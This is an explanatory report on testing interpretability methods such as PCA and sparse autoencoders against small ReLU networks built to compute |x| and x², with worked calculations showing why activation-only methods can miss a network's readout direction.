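# Testing interpretability methods on small ReLU networks that compute a known function

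## How a small ReLU network computes x²

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. When one of their methods produces an explanation of a large model, nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the method on a small network that computes a known function, such as x², the absolute value |x| or a Boolean formula. They either train the network to compute the function or set the weights by hand, then apply the method and check whether its explanation is correct.

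Squaring suits tests of interpretability methods because ReLU networks cannot compute it exactly. They can only produce straight lines joined at corners, and x² is curved everywhere, so even a tiny network has to combine several neurons to get close. Four neurons are enough to show how this works.

### Neurons, hinges and an exact |x|

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A neuron with a single input x, weight w and bias b computes ReLU(wx + b). The graph of this output against x is called a hinge, and it is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other.

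The simplest useful network has one input, one layer of such neurons, and one output. The middle layer is the "hidden" layer, and for any given x its neurons produce a list of numbers a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the hidden activations. It helps to picture this list as a point in a space with n dimensions, one per neuron. The output unit has no ReLU. It only takes a weighted sum:

y = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ + c

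Here c is the output bias, which is zero unless stated otherwise. The output weights v = (v₁, …, vₙ) form a vector in the space of hidden activations, and its direction is the readout direction. The output depends on the activations only through their position along v, so moving them perpendicular to v doesn't change the output.

Two neurons compute the absolute value with no error at all:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

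For x = 3 the hidden activations are (3, 0), for x = −3 they are (0, 3), and the output weights (1, 1) give 3 both times. Olah (2025), in the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this identity, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), as the known answer in a test of interpretability methods. Ordinary training also produces this solution. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with six hidden neurons to output the absolute values of three separate inputs, and it learned one "positive side" neuron and one "negative side" neuron for each input.

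### From hinges to a curve

The sum of several hinges is a line with several corners. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) points out that a network with one hidden layer of W neurons has at most W corners. The hidden layer alone determines where the corners can occur, and the output weights control how sharply the line bends at each one. A neuron with input weight w and output weight v changes the slope by v|w| as x increases past its corner.

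The slope of x² is 2x, which rises at a constant rate. A piecewise linear function can approximate this by increasing its slope by the same amount at regular intervals, as the four-neuron network below does. The network and all calculations on it in this section are original to this report.

- Hidden neurons: ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(x − ½), ReLU(−x − ½)
- Output weights: (½, ½, 1, 1)

| x | Hidden activations | Output | x² |
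|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 1, 0, ½) | 1 | 1 |
| −¾ | (0, ¾, 0, ¼) | 5/8 | 9/16 |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ | (¼, 0, 0, 0) | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| ½ | (½, 0, 0, 0) | ¼ | ¼ |
| 1 | (1, 0, ½, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 1½, 0) | 2½ | 4 |

Between 0 and ½ only the neuron ReLU(x) is active, and the output climbs with slope ½. At x = ½ the neuron ReLU(x − ½) switches on and adds 1 to the slope, which becomes 3/2. The other two neurons do the same job for negative x. From left to right the four slopes are −3/2, −½, ½ and 3/2, so the line bends by exactly 1 at each of its three corners. (Four neurons give only three corners here because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) share the one at zero.)

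The output equals x² at 0, ±½ and ±1. Between those points it is slightly too high, because a straight line joining two points on an upward-curving graph lies above the graph. On a piece running from p to q, the gap between line and curve works out as

(x − p)(q − x)

which is largest halfway along, where it equals ((q − p)/2)². If the hinges are a distance h apart, the largest error is therefore h²/4, and it is the same on every piece however steep the curve has become. With h = ½ this gives 1/16, the gap in the table at x = −¾ and x = ¼. The formula is standard. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, states it for spacings that are powers of one half, and Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, derive it from the general rule that the error of straight-line interpolation is at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative,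 which for x² is 2.

Adding neurons reduces the error quickly. With n neurons, half for each side of zero, the hinges on [−1, 1] are spaced h = 2/n apart. Each neuron in the pair at zero has output weight h, and each neuron in the later pairs has output weight 2h. The largest error is then 1/n². With ten neurons, the hinges are at 0, ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6 and ±0.8, and the largest error is 0.01.

Training would probably not produce these weights, because it usually minimises the average squared error and treats the five points where the four-neuron network equals x² no differently from any others. An output bias of −1/32 would halve the network's largest error but make its output wrong at all five points. This is one reason to set the weights by hand when the aim is a clear, known answer to check interpretability methods against.

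Depth is a cheaper route to accuracy than width. Yarotsky starts from a tent-shaped function g, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the interval [0, 1] and takes three ReLU neurons to build. Feeding g into itself doubles the number of teeth each time. If gₛ stands for g applied s times, then on [0, 1]

x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

and each further term cuts the largest error to a quarter. Jiao and colleagues show that a network five neurons wide can carry this out, with one extra layer for each term. With a single term the formula gives precisely the same line on [0, 1] as the four-neuron network, by a different arrangement of neurons.

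### The function, the readout direction and the mechanism

So "what does this network do?" has more than one right answer, and a method can answer one version of the question correctly but not another.

One target is the **function**, the rule that links input to output. To recover it, a method has to produce a formula or a stand-in that matches the network's output within a stated error, over a stated range, on inputs not used in the fitting. The four-neuron network matches x² to within 1/16 on [−1, 1], but at x = 2 it outputs 2½ instead of 4. A method that reported the bent line itself would be right everywhere. A tester has to decide beforehand whether the correct answer is x² or the bent line.

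The **readout direction** is the vector (½, ½, 1, 1). Only the direction counts, so the natural score is the cosine similarity between the vector u that a method returns and the true v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space this small, even a poor guess can score high. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1), which someone might guess with no information, has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, so it would pass a threshold of 0.9. But reading the activations along it and scaling the result to equal 1 at x = 1 gives 1/3 at x = ½, where the correct value is 1/4.

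Then there is the **mechanism**, the steps by which the weights turn input into output. Here is another network with four hidden neurons:

- Hidden neurons: ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x + ½), ReLU(x), ReLU(x − ½)
- Output weights: (−3/2, 1, 1, 1), with an output bias of 1

On [−1, 1], the second network produces exactly the same bent line as the first, so their outputs on that range can't distinguish them. The second network computes the line from left to right, starting at height 1 with a downward slope and adding 1 to the slope at each corner, without using separate neurons for positive and negative inputs. At x = −2, outside that range, the first network outputs 2½ and the second outputs 1. Setting the neuron ReLU(x) to zero also affects them differently. At x = 1, it reduces the first network's output from 1 to ½ and the second's from 1 to 0. An account of the mechanism succeeds if it describes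 where each neuron is active and what it contributes, and correctly predicts results like these.

Olah raises the same worry about transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder can match the layer on familiar data but compute the output differently, and so give different outputs on unfamiliar data. The worry is about mechanistic faithfulness, which means computing the output in the same way as the original layer.

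A fair marking scheme should treat networks as one mechanism if they differ only in the scaling or order of their neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. For example, ReLU(2x) with output weight ¼ gives the same result as ReLU(x) with output weight ½. The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. But the scheme has to mark the readout direction against the weights of the particular network under test, because rescaling a neuron changes that vector.

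When the network has a single output, anyone who can see the weights can read the readout direction v from them, so the interesting question is whether a method can find v without being given it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) describes this problem in a ten-neuron layer trained to approximate x², where only one direction affects the output and the nine perpendicular to it do not. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect methods that use only hidden activations to miss that direction.

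### Two methods that start from the activations

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure as running many inputs through a network, collecting the hidden activations and searching them for structure. Researchers hope that structure in the activations corresponds to structure in the computation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older of the two methods that recur in these tests. It looks for the directions along which the activations vary most. Let μ be the average activation vector and let

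C = E[(a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ]

be the covariance matrix, where E means the average over the inputs. For a direction u of length 1, the variance of the activations along u is uᵀCu. PCA picks the u that makes this as large as possible, then the best direction perpendicular to that one, and so on until the dimensions run out. A layer of four neurons yields at most four directions.

Sharkey and colleagues report that this limit is the main reason interpretability researchers moved on from PCA. Many of them believe that large networks hold more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works when the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time, because the overlaps then seldom cause trouble. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a small model to store five features in two dimensions. When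 all five were usually present, the model kept the two most important at right angles, much as PCA would, and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. Computation can overlap in the same way. In another of their experiments, 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse inputs, which would take 200 neurons if every input had its own pair.

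The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was designed for this situation. It is a separate small network that takes in the activations of the network under study and tries to reproduce them, with a wide middle layer of which only a few units may be active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which in the letters used here reads:

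z = f(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations a into a longer list z, using a function f such as the ReLU that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The decoder rebuilds an approximation â by adding up one direction for every active latent, and those directions, the columns of W_dec, are the SAE's candidates for features. On language models the list z is typically 16 to 64 times as long as a. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

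L = E[ ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, ‖z‖₁, sums the absolute values of the latents, which penalises having many of them active. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Some variants replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents.

At x = 1, the hidden activations of the four-neuron network are (1, 0, ½, 0). If an SAE's decoder directions have length 1, as they usually do, it can reconstruct this point perfectly with one latent for each active neuron. The latents have values 1 and ½, so the penalty is 1.5λ. It can also reconstruct the point perfectly with a single latent in the direction of the point itself. That latent has value √1.25, so the penalty is about 1.12λ, and the loss favours the single latent for this input. This comparison doesn't depend on the output weights (½,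 ½, 1, 1), which appear in neither the SAE's loss nor PCA's covariance matrix.

### Why a known answer is worth having

We have no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against, which Korznikov and colleagues call a critical challenge for the method. Judging an interpretation by its plausibility is a poor substitute. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they cite convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. One remedy they list is testing methods on toy networks with handcrafted weights, though they warn that a method tuned to toy networks may fail on larger ones.

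Knowing the function alone is not always enough. *How do neural networks regress cubic polynomials*, a project from the Wolfram Summer Research Institute, trained a network with four hidden layers to evaluate a cubic polynomial, given x and two coefficients, a and b. The network did so almost perfectly. The project then trained an SAE with 64 latents, at most four active at a time, on the 15 neurons of the last hidden layer. The SAE was excellent by the usual measure: its reconstructions had an R² of 0.995, where 1 would be perfect.

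Nine of the latents responded to a mixture of x and the coefficient a, close to x + 0.3a. This resembles the first step of the classical method for solving cubics, which substitutes x + a/3 to shift the curve sideways until it is centred. If the network were using the same trick, turning those latents up should have shifted the curve sideways, but it stretched the curve vertically instead. The post's answer to whether this confirms or refutes the interpretation is "Honestly, I don't know." Although the function was known, training had chosen the weights, so there was no known mechanism to check the interpretation against.

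## Why activations alone do not determine the feature a network uses

Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that researchers should expect mismatches like the one in the cubic-polynomial project, where an SAE described the activations well but the network did not respond to the SAE's latents as expected. A method that examines one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, but researchers usually want features of the model.

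They suggest defining the features of the activations as the pieces that give the shortest description, in bits, of the activations at each layer. The features of the model would be the pieces that give the simplest causal graph of the whole model. Each feature is a node in this graph, and an edge joins two nodes when one feature helps to compute the other. The simplest graph has the fewest edges and has separate modules for separate jobs.

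The two definitions give different features even in the four-neuron network for x². The input x fixes all four activations, so once the hinges are known, a short description of the activations only has to record x. The graph is simpler if it instead uses the position of the activations along the readout direction (½, ½, 1, 1), which is roughly x². With that position as its node, the graph has one edge to the output, compared with four if its nodes are the four neurons.

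The argument's premises are that some of the structure in a layer's activations does not affect what the model computes, and that some of the structure in the computation does not show up in any single layer's activations. If so, even a perfect description of the activations can include many directions that do not affect the computation and omit ones that do. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that a method needs some information about how the model uses the activations before it picks features. SAEs, PCA and the inspection of single neurons all lack this information. The criticism is not aimed at methods that draw on more of the network, such as transcoders.

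### Three ways to describe the wrong thing

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x and y, and the pairs (x, y) in all the available data lie on a complicated curve. The network treats x and y as independent and does not use the curve. Its activations are transformed copies of the inputs, so the curve also appears in them, and a researcher who finds it may think the network uses it. Real datasets contain far more such relationships than a model of limited size could learn to use. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore think fully understanding a model's activations could be harder than understanding the model.

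Another of their examples has a curve running through a ten-dimensional activation space. An SAE with 500 latents can describe the curve well by giving each short segment its own latent. The model instead uses 100 directions, which divide most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE's latents do but are much finer at a few crucial places. Few of the latents match the model's directions, even though both sets describe the same curve, and the activations don't show which places are crucial. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that SAEs trained on the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, find a set of latents that tile a curve in this way. That curve encodes each word's position in the text.

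The last of the three is about features that occur in combination. In this example, a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will assign one to each kind of object, because a red square then needs only one active latent ("red square") instead of two ("red" and "square"). The sparsity penalty favours one active latent over two, as it did for the four-neuron network at x = 1.

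Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge that SAEs do not always merge features. If k colours and k shapes were present at once, a dictionary of colour-shape pairs would need k² active latents, and a dictionary of separate features would need 2k. For k = 3 that is nine against six, so the sparsity penalty would favour separate features. But the model could be using the pairs in that case too, because the penalty favours the sparser description whether or not the model uses it.

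### One hidden layer, four functions

In Chughtai and Bushnaq's x² example, one direction matters only because the output weights project the activations onto it. A method that uses only the activations has no access to those weights.

A short proof shows why no method of this kind can be reliable. The proof and its calculations are original to this report. The proof keeps the hidden layer of the four-neuron network, with neurons ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(x − ½) and ReLU(−x − ½), and changes only the output weights.

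| Output weights | Function | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = ½ | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | \|x\| | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | x | −1 | ½ | 1 |
| (½, ½, 1, 1) | roughly x² | 1 | ¼ | 1 |
| (½, −½, 1, −1) | roughly x\|x\| | −1 | ¼ | 1 |

For any x, all four networks have the same hidden activations. A method that takes in nothing else receives the same data four times, so it has to give the same answer four times. (An SAE starts from random weights and can give different answers on different runs, but the differences have nothing to do with the output weights.)

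No single direction is correct for all four networks. The readout direction for x² is perpendicular to the one for x|x|, and the squares of a vector's cosines with two perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. A direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the x² readout therefore has a cosine of at most 0.44 to the x|x| readout.

Returning several directions helps only a little. PCA's directions are all perpendicular to one another, but the readouts for |x| and x² have a cosine of 0.45, so PCA can't return both. A wide SAE could have a latent for each of the four readouts, but nothing in the activations would show which one a particular network uses. There are also many more than four candidates, since every choice of output weights gives a readout direction. A list guaranteed to include a direction with a cosine of at least 0.9 to the true readout needs at least 27 directions in a four-dimensional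 space and more than 6,000 in a ten-dimensional one, whereas an SAE 64 times as wide as a ten-neuron layer has 640 latents.

The networks for |x| and x also give zero weight to the last two neurons, so these neurons do not affect the output. Their activations still vary with x, and therefore contribute to the variance that PCA ranks and to the error that an SAE is trained to reduce.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove a much larger result of the same kind. Their task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs, where each input is either on or off and only a few are on at once. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs. They give the hidden layer random input weights and no biases, and don't train it. If the layer is wide enough, every AND has a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activations, that gives the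 right answer to within a small error.

In the readout direction for one pair of inputs, a neuron gets a positive entry if its weights from the two inputs have the same sign, and a negative entry of the same size otherwise. When both inputs are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the neurons with positive entries are more active on average. (With only those two inputs on and weights of standard deviation 1, the averages are 0.80 and 0.33.) Hänni and colleagues scale the entries so that the weighted sum of activations is about 1 when both inputs are on. When either input is off, the positive and negative contributions cancel on average. The remaining error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons.

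A researcher who looked for "input 12 and input 407" in this layer's activations would find it, even though nobody trained the layer to compute any of those ANDs and no later layer uses them. Hänni and colleagues conclude that finding a concept in a model's activations may not be strong evidence that the model uses it, and they advise caution about how many SAE features models use.

### What training adds

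The proof about the four networks has a gap because it uses output weights set by hand. In a trained network, the hidden layer and output weights develop together, so the activations may give some evidence about the readout. For example, computing |x| does not require hinges at ±½, so finding them there would suggest that the network was trained to compute a different function.

A standard calculation shows how strong the hints can be. A neuron with input weight w, bias b and output weight v contributes v·ReLU(wx + b) to the output. Increasing w and b by one per cent changes this contribution exactly as much as increasing v by one per cent. The training loss L therefore satisfies

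w ∂L/∂w + b ∂L/∂b = v ∂L/∂v

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. If the steps are very small, w² + b² and v² change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. A network that starts with all its weights near zero therefore ends with |v| close to √(w² + b²).

In such a network, neurons with large input weights also have large output weights, so someone who knows the range of inputs could estimate the sizes of the output weights from the activations, but not their signs. The neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) satisfy the rule with output weights (1, 1), which give |x|, and also with (1, −1), which give x. Both networks have zero error on their own task, so training on either task could produce the same hidden layer. A layer of ten neurons has 512 possible sign patterns, even if a pattern and the same pattern with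 every sign flipped count as one.

Common optimisers only roughly follow this rule, and other hints may exist. The proof shows that activation-only methods can't be guaranteed to work, but they may still often do well on trained networks.

### "Just read the output weights"

The obvious objection to the x² example is that the readout direction is directly visible in the weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this and offer a harder case.

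In a hypothetical example, a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 different functions. Each function has its own input, which is rarely active, and needs ten neurons, as x² did. The layer writes its results into a vector of 10,000 numbers called the residual stream, from which later layers read. Giving every function its own neurons would require 800,000 neurons, so each neuron has to serve 20 functions on average. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace of the activations, and these subspaces overlap. Later layers may use only one direction in each subspace.

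Here the output weights are still known, but they are no longer enough to identify the features the network uses. They form a matrix with 10,000 rows, none of which corresponds to a single function. The matrix narrows the search because it can pass on at most 10,000 of the 40,000 dimensions, and the other 30,000 have no effect on later layers. But the 80,000 results overlap in the remaining 10,000 dimensions, and separating them requires knowing what the later layers read.

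An activation-only method could also fail here without anyone noticing. The directions it found would tend to lie near the subspaces of particular functions, so the inputs that activated them most would seem to share a theme. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect such directions to make partial sense when inspected but to interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

Could a network really fit in so many functions? For support, they cite *Circuits in Superposition*, a mathematical construction from the research organisation Apollo Research that packs many small networks into a large one. Its sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrects an error in the calculations and puts the limit, ignoring logarithms, at about

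T = D² / (z²d²)

where T is the number of small networks, d is the width of each, D is the width of the large network, and z is the number in use at once. With D = 40,000, d = 10 and T = 80,000, this allows z to be about 14. Including the logarithm from the worst-case estimate reduces it to about 4. The example is therefore plausible if only a few functions are active at a time. It may be easier than the formula suggests, since the largest errors in the construction only appear from the second layer onwards and the example has one layer.

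As a rough check, the hand-coded networks in *Rotations in Superposition* worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004, and the imagined layer is just above that, at 0.005. This does not show that training produces such layers. *Circuits in Superposition* says that real networks probably don't work exactly as its construction does, and that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in the right way to encourage such a construction.

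### Checking a feature by changing it

A method might return features that the model doesn't use. To test a feature, jake_mendel suggested changing it while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected (forum comment, in *All of jake_mendel's Comments + Replies*).

This test works very well on the four networks above. Adding 0.1 to one hidden neuron at a time and measuring the change in the output gives all four output weights, which are enough to distinguish the networks. But the test succeeds because it uses the rest of the network, so the activations alone were not enough. Chughtai and Bushnaq say in the discussion that working out the model's features from its later computation is the entire task of a decomposition.

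Testing only whether a candidate direction has an effect is much weaker. In the x² network, the uninformed guess (1, 1, 1, 1) would pass because it is so close to the true readout direction. Chughtai and Bushnaq also say in their replies that interventions give some evidence that a feature matters but don't distinguish the true feature from a nearby direction.

A direction can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input and replace part of its activations with the values from another input. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching along a direction can produce the expected effect through a normally dormant pathway.

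In a layer with two neurons, the first might be 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, while the output equals the activation of the second. In normal use the second neuron is always 0, so the output never responds to the concept. A researcher takes an input without the concept, with activations (0, 0), and patches in the component along (1, 1) from an input with the concept, whose activations are (1, 0). The patched activations are (½, ½), and the output changes from 0 to ½. This makes it look as if the model uses the concept along (1, 1), although the output doesn't depend on the concept in normal use.

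Researchers disagree about how often this should worry them. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) shows that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a researcher who applied it strictly would reject good explanations as well as bad ones.

jake_mendel also recommended controls. A researcher can replace the data with random data, or replace the model's weights with random ones, and run the method again. If the results look just as good, they were not evidence of anything the model had learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that a common way of scoring SAEs fails the second of these controls. The score measures how well a written explanation of a latent matches the inputs that activate it, and it doesn't tell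 a trained language model from a random one. The four networks suggest a stricter control, which is to keep the hidden layer and change only the output weights. An activation-only method will fail it every time.

### Does the description have to match the model?

Some commenters questioned whether the mismatch matters. One argued that SAEs are valuable mostly because they translate a model's representations into a description people can read. On this view, it is useful to learn that a model represents red and square things, even if the SAE has a feature for "red square" and the model uses separate features for "red" and "square". Researchers can still recover the influence of "red" on later layers by adding up the influences of "red square" and "red circle".

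Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same defence would work for individual neurons. Every feature of the model is a combination of neurons, and the list of neuron activations describes the layer with no error, which no SAE achieves. Yet hardly anyone considers that list an explanation. The commenter accepted the comparison but thought it left out readability, because people can't tell what concepts a model represents by looking at raw neurons.

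Which side is right depends on what the description is for. Readable features that only correlate with what the model does may be enough for learning what kinds of input a layer distinguishes. They are worse for predicting what the model will do after an intervention or on unfamiliar inputs, as the cubic network showed. Chughtai and Bushnaq think that even in monitoring, a feature without a clean causal role could mislead the people watching it.

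Another commenter pointed out that weights alone aren't enough either. Someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are. That information comes from the inputs and the activations they produce. Recent work has moved towards using both weights and activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) treats the two as complementary and describes each piece of the weights by the activation features it reads or writes.

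Bushnaq later extended the argument in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggesting that the features a model uses may not fit into any single dictionary. Suppose a language model has 1,000 features for animals, all within a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Circuits that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while other circuits, which may also deal with houses or economies, read the size direction. The activations can be written as a sum over the animals or as a sum over the attributes. Adding the two sums gives twice the activations, so a dictionary can't include all 1,050 features at their proper values.

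Using only animals or only attributes as the nodes of the causal graph makes circuits that use the other set hard to follow. A circuit that reads size needs a thousand edges if the nodes are animals, and a circuit that reads "elephant" needs fifty if they are attributes. A commenter called chanind objected that an elephant in this model is only a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq answered that the model has circuits for that particular bundle, and that a graph made only of attributes would hide them, much as a graph of neurons does.

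Chughtai and Bushnaq see three possible ways forward. First, researchers could guess in advance how the model organises its computation, but that is what the method is supposed to find out. Second, they could combine information from several layers, although this is not enough by itself. A commenter gave the example of a layer that only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve, and Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that a method trained on both sides of that layer would still cut the curve into segments. Third, researchers could decompose the weights directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) attempts this and expects the resulting components to ignore directions that have no effect later in the network.

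It is still unclear how strongly this argument counts against current practice. jake_mendel observed that most researchers decompose each layer first and work out the circuits afterwards, expecting the first step to bring them closer to the model's features even if they have to revise the result. The post gives reasons to doubt this expectation but doesn't show that it is wrong. Bushnaq agreed that the argument is "not a knockdown argument", which is why the title uses "may be doomed" and not "is doomed". The x² example was a thought experiment when the post came out, though according to a footnote it would be easy to run.

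## What PCA and sparse autoencoders find in a network that computes x²

The network is small enough to work out PCA's result by hand, using a few integrals. Suppose x is uniformly distributed on [−1, 1]. The calculations on the |x| and x² networks in this section are original to this report.

### PCA on the |x| network

The hidden activations are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each neuron has an average activation of 1/4 and a variance of 5/48. The two neurons are never active together, so the average of their product is zero and their covariance is 0 − (1/4)² = −1/16. Because the variances are equal and the covariance is negative, PCA's first direction is (1, −1)/√2 and its second is (1, 1)/√2.

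The activations' position along (1, −1)/√2 is x/√2, with variance 1/6, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Their position along (1, 1)/√2 is |x|/√2, with variance 1/24. So 80% of the variance lies along x, which the network discards, and 20% lies along |x|, which is the network's entire output.

One of the principal components, (1, 1)/√2, is exactly the readout direction, which is the only direction that affects the output. But PCA ranks it last, so a researcher who kept only the top component would discard it.

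No set of inputs would make |x| vary more than x. The variance of x is E[x²] − (E[x])², the variance of |x| is E[x²] − (E|x|)², and E|x| is always at least |E[x]|.

According to a comment under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, activations in trained networks can be similarly biased toward easy, linear features over difficult, nonlinear ones. Interpretations based on activations can then miss features the model is computing. In the x² network, x is the linear feature and |x| is the nonlinear one.

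### PCA on the x² network

The four-neuron network has hidden neurons ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(x − ½) and ReLU(−x − ½), and its readout direction is (½, ½, 1, 1). Replacing x with −x swaps the first neuron with the second and the third with the fourth. Because of this symmetry, every PCA direction has the form (p, −p, q, −q) or (p, p, q, q), and the covariance matrix splits into two small blocks:

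- for (p, −p, q, −q), variances 1/6 and 1/48, covariance 5/96
- for (p, p, q, q), variances 1/24 and 5/384, covariance 1/48

Solving each block gives two components.

| Component | Direction | Share of variance | Cosine with readout | Change in output per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, −0.67, 0.22, −0.22) | 75.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.63, 0.63, 0.33, 0.33) | 21.7% | 0.81 | 1.28 |
| 3 | (−0.22, 0.22, 0.67, −0.67) | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
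| 4 | (−0.33, −0.33, 0.63, 0.63) | 0.9% | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The first principal component has a correlation of 0.999 with x. It explains three quarters of the variance, but moving the activations along it doesn't change the output. The readout direction is a mixture of components 2 and 4. A 99% variance cutoff would keep the first three components and drop component 4, which makes up 34% of the readout direction's squared length.

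Component 2 is the best single candidate, but its cosine of 0.81 is lower than the 0.95 of the uninformed guess (1, 1, 1, 1). Its values look much better than its direction because they correlate at 0.99 with both the network's output and x².

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because almost anything that rises steadily with |x| correlates highly with x² on this range, and |x| alone correlates at 0.97. The table below compares four directions. In the last column, each direction's values are scaled to equal 1 at x = 1.

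| Direction | Cosine with readout | Correlation with output | Value at x = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0), which reads \|x\| | 0.45 | 0.970 | 0.50 |
| PCA's component 2 | 0.81 | 0.990 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.33 |
| The readout direction | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The network's output becomes three times as steep when x passes ½, but component 2 becomes only about one and a half times as steep, so its graph is closer to a slightly bent |x| than to a parabola. All four rows would pass a test that accepted any correlation above 0.95.

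A direction close to the true readout can still recover the function badly. If the readout direction is tilted towards component 1 until its cosine with the true readout falls to 0.9, its values correlate at only 0.67 with the output, because component 1 varies so much. Since a poor direction can also nearly recover the function, a method needs separate scores for the direction and the function.

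Component 2 tracks the output closely despite not matching the readout direction because PCA describes how the activations vary, while the readout direction describes how the output weights combine them. If we fit each neuron's activation as a straight-line function of the output, the four slopes form a vector that shows how the activations typically change as the output rises. This vector has a cosine of 0.9996 with component 2, but only 0.83 with the readout direction. Commenters under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* discussed a related distinction between the best vector for detecting a feature and the best vector for changing it, which can differ whenever features overlap.

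PCA's components also depend on the input distribution, even when the network and its readout direction stay the same. If x is uniform on [0, 1] instead, two of the four neurons never switch on, and the best component's cosine with the readout direction drops from 0.81 to 0.57. SAEs have the same weakness. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* notes that the latents they learn depend heavily on their training dataset.

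The thought experiment in that post used ten neurons, and the extra neurons make little difference to the PCA results. With hinges at 0, ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6 and ±0.8, the top two principal components account for 72.1% and 24.8% of the variance. The second component has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the readout direction, and its values have a correlation of 0.99 with the output. About a third of the readout direction's squared length lies in components that together account for 1% of the variance.

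### What an SAE learns from the same activations

An SAE does not look for large variance. Its loss is low when a few latents with small values reconstruct the activations accurately.

On the |x| network, two latents that point along the two neurons reconstruct every activation vector perfectly, with one active at a time. The active latent equals |x|, so the average penalty is 0.5λ. An SAE could instead use a latent along the readout direction (1, 1)/√2. That latent takes the same value for x and −x, so a second latent, along (1, −1)/√2 or its opposite, would have to be active to recover the sign. Both active latents would equal |x|/√2, so the average penalty would rise to 0.71λ.

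The loss therefore favours the neurons' own directions. On the |x| network, the SAE finds the mechanism, which consists of one neuron for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. But neither latent has a cosine above 0.71 with the readout direction, which PCA does find.

On the x² network, the neurons' own directions are no longer the cheapest choice. They reconstruct the activations perfectly at an average penalty of 0.625λ, but another set of four latents does so at 0.530λ. For positive x it consists of

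- A = ReLU(a₁ − 2a₃), which writes the direction (1, 0, 0, 0)
- B = √5 a₃, which writes the direction (2, 0, 1, 0)/√5

and two mirror-image latents do the same for negative x. Direction B is where the activations point at x = 1. With a decoder bias of zero, even an unlimited number of latents couldn't push the penalty below 0.523λ while keeping the reconstruction perfect, because the latents' values can never add up to less than the length of the vector they reconstruct.

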